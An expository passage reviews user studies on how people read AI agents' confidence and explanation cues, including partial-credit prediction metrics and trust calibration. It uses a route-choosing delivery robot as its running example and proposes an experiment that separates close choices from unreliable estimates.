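Studies of robot movement have asked people how confident a robot looks. In *Anatomy of Uncertainty* (2026), 55 people compared pairs of movements that differed in one respect. When the difference was the length of a pause, 46 thought the robot with the shorter pause looked more confident and two chose the one with the longer pause. When it was how sharply the robot accelerated on its approach, 49 chose the sharper acceleration and one chose the gentler. *Expressive Robot Motion Timing* (2018) also found that pausing made a robot seem less confident. Its participants' comments suggested that they took a pause to mean the robot was planning, unsure or trying to locate something.

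A builder could therefore make the delivery robot hesitate when two routes are nearly tied, and operators would probably notice. But they would have to guess whether the robot had two good routes or was unsure of its estimates. The comments suggest that many would assume it was unsure, which would be wrong at the market square.

Asking people whether they understood a cue cannot replace testing them. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained agents with four different goals in the video game *Ms. Pacman*, such as eating dots or losing a life as fast as possible. The 100 participants saw an explanation of an agent's decision and picked its goal from the four, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

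| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of a similar situation from training | 53.0% |
| Rewards the agent expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Sentence describing the next action | 28.7% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% |

People's ratings of ease or understanding did not correlate with their accuracy for any of the four. When people saw the sentence describing the next action, the answers they were more confident in were less often right. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, had already argued that ratings show people's opinions of an explanation and that researchers should also measure what people can do with it. The 2022 user trial has the same weakness, since it relied on people's ratings of sentences about Q-values and success probabilities.

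### Giving partial credit for predictions

Prediction is the more common test, and researchers usually mark each answer right or wrong. In *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems*, Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues (2025) point out that a participant who picked the agent's second choice then scores the same as one who picked its thirteenth. They propose three measures that use the agent's valuations to give partial credit.

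*Loss in value* is the value of the action the agent chose minus the value of the action the participant predicted. *Loss in rank* is how many places apart the two actions are in the agent's ranking. The table shows both measures for some wrong predictions about the robot.

| State | Predicted route | Loss in value | Loss in rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Second best | 0.2 | 1 |
| A | Third best | 6.0 | 2 |
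| B | Second best | 4.0 | 1 |
| C | Fourth best | 0.3 | 3 |

Loss in rank scores predicting the second-best route as equally bad in A and B, although one would add 12 seconds and the other four minutes. It also scores the prediction in C as the worst, although that route would add only 18 seconds. Its advantage is that it works when the values have no meaningful unit. Loss in value is better for a study of closeness, but a few decisions with very large differences can dominate a participant's total.

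The third measure, a modified *rank-biased overlap*, scores a group of participants. The researchers rank the actions by how many participants predicted each one and leave out those that nobody predicted. They compare this list with the agent's ranking, starting with the first place in each, then the first two places, and so on. At depth d, the overlap X(d) is the number of actions that appear in the top d of both lists, divided by d or by the length of the shorter list, whichever is smaller. The score is

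X(k)pᵏ + ((1 − p)/p) Σ X(d)pᵈ

where the sum runs from d = 1 to k, the length of the longer list, and p sets how much weight the lower places get. Suppose 12 of 20 operators predict Mill Road and 8 predict Canal Street. The top places do not match, so X(1) is 0, but the top two contain the same routes, so X is 1 from there on. With p at 0.9, the score is 0.9. If the votes were the other way round, it would be 1.

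Koujalgi and colleagues changed the standard formula because it gave odd results. One group unanimously predicted the agent's best move and scored 0.57, while a group that also cast some votes for the third-best move scored 0.65. The modified formula gives these groups 1 and 0.955, respectively. It still uses only ranks, so the operators' score of 0.9 would be the same in state A and state B.

### The study with 36 squares

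To test the measures, Koujalgi and colleagues recruited 86 people at Oregon State University, none of whom studied computer science. The participants watched an agent play the same enlarged version of noughts and crosses that Dodge and colleagues had used. Each of eight groups saw none, one, two or all three of the score displays from that earlier work. After watching three games, participants predicted four of the agent's moves and explained each prediction.

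Participants chose one of the board's 36 squares. The paper also gives the number of possible actions as 144, multiplying the 36 squares by 4. But the 4 is the number of pieces in a winning row, so it does not add any choices.

Ten people predicted the first move correctly, three the second, three the third and 80 the fourth. (A caption in the paper gives 89.5% for the fourth, which would be 77 people.) The fourth move won the game, so it was easy to foresee. With nearly everyone getting the same result on each move, the groups did not differ significantly when predictions were marked right or wrong.

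With partial credit, predictions of the second and third moves went from nearly all wrong to nearly all good. On the second move, 61.6% of participants chose the same wrong square, which was among the agent's top four choices, so most people had made a sensible prediction that the usual marking would count as a failure. But because nearly all predictions now counted as good, scores could again differ little between groups.

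The only significant result was for loss in rank on the first move (p = 0.0423). The group that saw scores on the board together with scores ordered from best to worst did worse than the others. Its predictions were on average 15.4 places below the agent's choice, compared with 10.6 for people who saw no display. Without this group, the remaining groups no longer differed significantly (p = 0.681). Because the researchers compared several measures on several predictions, a single result just below 0.05 is weak evidence and no reason to avoid combining the two displays.

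Koujalgi and colleagues also reanalysed the predictions from the strategy-game experiment first reported by Anderson and colleagues in 2019, measuring how far each prediction fell below the agent's best option in value and in rank. At the first decision, the agent valued its four possible targets at 31, −28, −284 and −313. Someone who predicted the second target would lose 59 points and someone who predicted the third would lose 315, although these are adjacent ranks. Neither loss in value (p = 0.87) nor loss in rank (p = 0.59) differed significantly between the groups with and without explanations. Strict scoring therefore does not fully explain why the original study found no clear effect on prediction.

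The 36-square study could have tested comprehension by asking participants which of the agent's first two moves was the closer decision. On the first move, the agent valued its best square at 0.2118 and the second best at 0.2009, a gap of 0.0109. On the second move, the gap was 0.0427, about four times as large. The researchers instead asked participants to predict the next square and give a reason, and showed them the agent's scores for a move only after they had predicted it.

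Partial credit based on the value or rank of the predicted action cannot solve this problem, because the operator who always predicts Canal Street gets a perfect score in both A and B without noticing the near tie.

### Whether trust rises where the agent deserves it

Many studies of explanations report how much people trusted the agent. Higher trust is only desirable if the agent was reliable, so a study has to compare trust in right and wrong decisions or in better and worse agents. The 2018 driving study compared trust in a stronger and a weaker policy. Two relevant studies show how much harder the results are to interpret when trust is reported as a single average.

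Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, compared probability scores with six other kinds of explanation and with no explanation. Their 286 participants answered multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, such as which pet someone owned, with suggestions from a virtual agent. The researchers wrote all the suggestions and explanations by hand, so this was not a reinforcement-learning agent. In the main part of the study, 5 of the agent's 14 suggestions were wrong.

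Participants rated the explanations on a 30-question survey. Probability scores, shown as a table with a percentage for each of the four answers, had the lowest mean rating, 145. The other explanations scored between 164 and 177, all significantly higher than the probability table, and the group without explanations scored 158. The highest-rated explanation named the second most likely answer and described what would have to change for it to become the most likely.

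None of the explanations made a significant difference to trust, the number of correct answers, or how often people accepted right or wrong suggestions. People who trusted the agent more answered slightly more questions correctly, but this is weak evidence of good judgement, because someone who followed every suggestion would have been right on 9 of the 14 questions.

The study was also a poor test of whether scores help people spot errors, because the explanations always supported the agent's suggestion, even when that suggestion was wrong. A percentage can only help people tell good suggestions from bad ones if it tends to be lower for the bad ones, so a builder should check calibration and AUROC before running a user study.

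Another group saw only the top percentage, in a sentence such as "85% of experts agreed on this answer." After each question, participants rated how well they understood the agent's reasoning. The sentence averaged 65 and the full table 35, on a scale that allowed negative ratings. Silva and colleagues warn against relying on a single survey item, and they suggest that mentioning experts gave people a reason for the answer, which the scores alone did not. The higher-rated sentence also left out the runner-up's percentage, which a user needs to recognise a near tie. A builder who relied on these ratings could therefore remove the information that shows how close the choice was.

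*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Increasing User Trust in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a smaller study that did use reinforcement-learning agents, describes an interface for agents that play the Atari game *Amidar*. A graph plotted the error in the agent's value estimate for the current situation against that situation's distance from the nearest one in its training data. A short text interpreted the graph, and other panels showed whether the agent would still do well after small changes to the game. The interface gave users signs of how uncertain the agent's estimates were, but did not show how close the choice between actions was. The error cannot be computed live because the game must first be played to the end.

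Eighteen people watched three agents, either with or without this interface. Average trust was 3.32 out of 5 with it and 2.6 without. This difference is statistically significant according to the paper's abstract, but not according to its results section (p = 0.058). That value appears to come from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.12. Acceptance of the system was significantly higher with the interface, at 4.02 versus 2.67 (p = 0.03). People with the interface also had about 15 minutes of training, while the others had less than five, which may account for some of the difference between the groups.

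It is doubtful whether the agents deserved more trust. The researchers built the interface because their agent played well only in situations almost identical to its training. When they removed one enemy from the game, which should have made it easier, the agent did worse on average. A good interface would raise trust in situations familiar to the agent and lower it in unfamiliar ones, but the questionnaire produced only one trust score per person, so it could not show whether this happened. Participants who had used the interface were only slightly better at predicting how well the agents would perform in 36 still images.

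### Confidence displays in other tasks

Studies of people who receive advice from other kinds of AI also provide evidence on reliance. The best recent example is a puzzle experiment in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026). A human helper sees a target pattern and describes the pieces required to make it, and a language model picks them from a set of 24. The helper normally cannot see which piece the model placed.

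The researchers showed 210 people recordings of such conversations. After each of the model's messages, participants estimated how likely the model was to have picked the right piece, rated how confident it sounded, and said whether they would accept the move or intervene. The model had picked the right piece only about 36% of the time, so a careful helper should have questioned many of its moves.

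Each participant saw one of five versions. The first used the original messages, which often just repeated the helper's words. The second added a precise description of the chosen piece. The third also added doubt to about half of the wrong moves, which the researchers selected using the correct answers. In the fourth, the doubt appeared whenever the model's own uncertainty was high. The fifth kept the original messages but let participants see the board.

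| Version | Sounded confident (0–100) | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 85.5 | 79.0% | 78.3% | 0.7 |
| With description | 85.7 | 78.6% | 57.1% | 21.5 |
| Description, doubt on wrong moves | 58.5 | 73.7% | 36.4% | 37.3 |
| Description, doubt from the model's uncertainty | 56.6 | 60.1% | 50.2% | 10.0 |
| Original message, board visible | 83.3 | 64.8% | 30.1% | 34.8 |

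The model sounded about equally unsure to participants in both versions that expressed doubt, so they had noticed the cue in both. They made much better decisions when the researchers had put the doubt in the right place than when it came from the model's own uncertainty. In the second case, they accepted fewer right moves and more wrong ones. A test that only asked how confident the model sounded would not have shown this difference.

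The model's uncertainty was a poor guide to its errors. Of the 42 moves it flagged as uncertain in this version, 29 (69%) were wrong, but about 64% of all the moves were wrong, so flags placed at random would have done nearly as well. When the model flagged a right move, users accepted it only 49% of the time, compared with 87% for the same moves with a description alone. However, none of the differences between this version and the one with only a description was statistically significant, so it is less certain that the flags did harm than that they brought no benefit.

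The added description lowered acceptance of wrong moves by 21 points without making the model sound less confident. It helped because people could compare the piece with what they had asked for. Similarly, a description such as "via Canal Street, past the school" may help a robot's operator more than a confidence percentage.

Participants in this experiment said what they would do but could not affect the game, so they might behave differently in live work. The uncertainty was also about which piece the helper meant, not which action was most valuable.

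Poelitz and colleagues summarise older findings that point the same way. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues found that people were more likely to accept recommendations with high confidence scores than those with low ones, but their decisions did not improve because they struggled with the same cases as the AI. In 2022, Rechkemmer and Yin found that an AI's stated confidence affected whether people believed its answers, but the accuracy people had observed had a stronger effect on whether they accepted them.

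These tasks all have right answers, so low confidence is a reason for caution. But when an agent is nearly tied between two good routes, either is acceptable. An operator who treats the near tie like a low confidence score will waste time on a decision that hardly matters, and none of these studies can show how often that happens. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) still calls for user studies to determine which displays of an agent's uncertainty lead to appropriate reliance.

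### A test that separates closeness from doubt

A builder can run such a study on a single tool. Above all, the study needs to include both close and clear choices, each with both reliable and unreliable estimates, to reveal which participants confuse the closeness of a choice with the reliability of the estimates. For the robot, the four kinds of decision might look like this.

| Decision | Best route's lead in each of five networks (minutes) | Was the choice close? | Sensible response |
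|---|---|---|---|
| Close, reliable | 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 | Yes | Choose by preference |
| Clear, reliable | 3.8, 3.9, 4.0, 4.1, 4.2 | No | Follow the robot, unless something outside the reward matters |
| Close, unreliable | 5, 3, 0, −3, −4 | Yes, on average | Check |
| Clear, unreliable | 9, 7, 4, 1, −1 | No, on average | Check |

The builder should choose ten decisions of each kind, 40 in total, and fix the limits in advance, for example an average lead of under 30 seconds for "close" and over three minutes for "clear". Disagreement between networks is not enough to show which estimates are reliable, so the builder should also simulate both routes. In the reliable decisions, the simulated lead should match the estimate. In half of the unreliable ones, the robot's choice should be at least three minutes slower than the alternative, so that following it blindly wastes time.

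Maps with close choices should otherwise look like the rest. If close choices always appear at busy junctions, participants can answer by looking at the junction instead of the certainty cue. A small pilot will show which decisions everyone or no one gets right, as happened with the 36 squares.

Each participant should see only one version of the cue. For the robot, useful versions would be the sentence that names only the winner, the sentence about closeness, and the sentence that adds how uncertain the estimates are. Another group should see the map and the robot's choice with no cue. If that group does as well as the others, people are not using the cue.

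To test whether participants understand the cue, researchers keep it on the screen and ask, "According to the robot's estimates, how much longer would the next-best route take?" Participants choose between "less than 30 seconds" and "more than three minutes". The words "according to the robot's estimates" give the question a correct answer even when the estimates are poor. A second question, "How much do the estimates agree?", tests whether participants understand the uncertainty. A group whose cue contains no information about uncertainty can only guess the answer to this second question.

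**Testing reliance.** Participants then decide what to do with the parcel. They can follow the robot, take the other route, or spend one minute calling someone on site who knows which is faster. In the unreliable decisions, following the robot loses at least three minutes half the time, or at least 1.5 minutes on average, so calling saves time on average. In the reliable decisions, calling wastes a minute. Koujalgi and colleagues suspected that some of their participants made little effort because they had nothing to gain from answering carefully, so participants in this test should get a bonus for the minutes they save.

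The trip results should stay hidden until the end. Otherwise people may rely on how often the robot has been right so far, as Rechkemmer and Yin's findings suggest, and pay less attention to the cue.

At the end, participants predict the robot's route at new junctions without any cue. Loss in value is the best score for these predictions because it can be converted into minutes. The test measures what people have learned about the robot's habits, and a cue can work well without improving that knowledge.

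The builder should also record how long people take. Wang and colleagues, in their paper on uncertain measurements, cite one experiment where showing uncertainty saved time when the uncertainty was low, and another where it slowed people down. The builder should also ask participants whether they noticed the cue, since half the users in the second AI2T study missed it. One user who did notice it said they "definitely would have stopped teaching it earlier" without the low scores, Weitekamp and colleagues report.

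The number of participants a study needs depends on how much people differ. If accuracy has a standard deviation of 12 percentage points between people, a study needs about 47 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 7-point difference between two groups. The *Amidar* study had 18 people in total, and Poelitz and colleagues had 41 to 43 per group.

### Reading the scores

Suppose a participant sees the 20 close and 20 clear choices, and answers "close" for 16 of the close ones and 10 of the clear ones. The *hit rate* is 16 out of 20, or 80%, and the *false alarm rate* is 10 out of 20, or 50%. The participant was right about 16 close choices and the other 10 clear ones, so overall accuracy is 26 out of 40, or 65%.

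The hit rate alone would overstate the participant's ability, since someone who answered "close" every time would score 100%. The overall accuracy is above the 50% expected from guessing, but it doesn't show which kind of mistake the participant tended to make. Another person might recognise 10 of the close choices and call only 4 of the clear ones "close". That person would also be 65% accurate, but would have erred towards "clear" instead of "close".

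Signal detection theory, a method psychologists use for such yes-or-no judgements, separates the ability to tell the cases apart from the tendency to prefer one answer. The usual measure of ability is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

where z converts a percentage into its position on a standard bell curve. For the first participant, d′ is 0.84 − 0, or 0.84. For the second, it is 0 − (−0.84), which is the same. Zero would mean that a person could not tell close from clear at all, and a hit rate of 90% with a false alarm rate of 10% would give 2.56.

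Both participants can therefore tell the two kinds of choice apart, but not well. The first leans towards "close" and would often treat a four-minute difference as a matter of taste. The second leans towards "clear" and would overlook half of the near ties where a preference could have decided. Removing the bias would raise accuracy only from 65% to about 66% at the same d′, so the cue itself has to make the difference easier to see.

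If most people in a group lean towards the same answer, the display is a likely cause. Bars that start at zero can make people more likely to judge a choice "close", and a scale fitted to each state can make them more likely to judge it "clear".

One person's results are too noisy to support such conclusions. With 20 choices of each kind, the 30-point difference between the first participant's two rates has a standard error of about 14 points. The builder should compute the rates for each person and compare the group averages.

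The builder can learn more from the false alarms by splitting them by reliability. If five of the ten came from clear choices with reliable estimates and five from clear choices with unreliable ones, the participant found the margin hard to read. If one came from the reliable choices and nine from the unreliable ones, the participant could read the margin well enough but mistook disagreement between the estimates for a near tie. A larger or better-scaled chart would not help this participant. The tool would have to show the margin and the reliability of the estimates separately, and the builder would have to test the change on a new group.

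Studies should score reliance separately. The simplest score is the average minutes lost per decision compared with the best possible response. Poelitz and colleagues' measure, the acceptance rate for right decisions minus the rate for wrong ones, shows whether people are selective. It should leave out near ties with reliable estimates, where people lose only 12 seconds by taking the other route and may have a good reason to take it. Calling someone on site also lowers the acceptance rate, even when the call is sensible, so minutes lost should be the main result.

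The builder can use the combination of scores to decide what to fix. If people understand both the margin and the doubt but still follow the robot where the estimates are poor, the cue may need to state what to do, as in "check the route if the parcel is urgent". If they lose few minutes but cannot say which choices were close, they may be responding to a colour or a warning without knowing what it means. That may be enough for someone who only has to decide when to call for help, but an operator who has to weigh a near tie against a preference needs to recognise the near tie.
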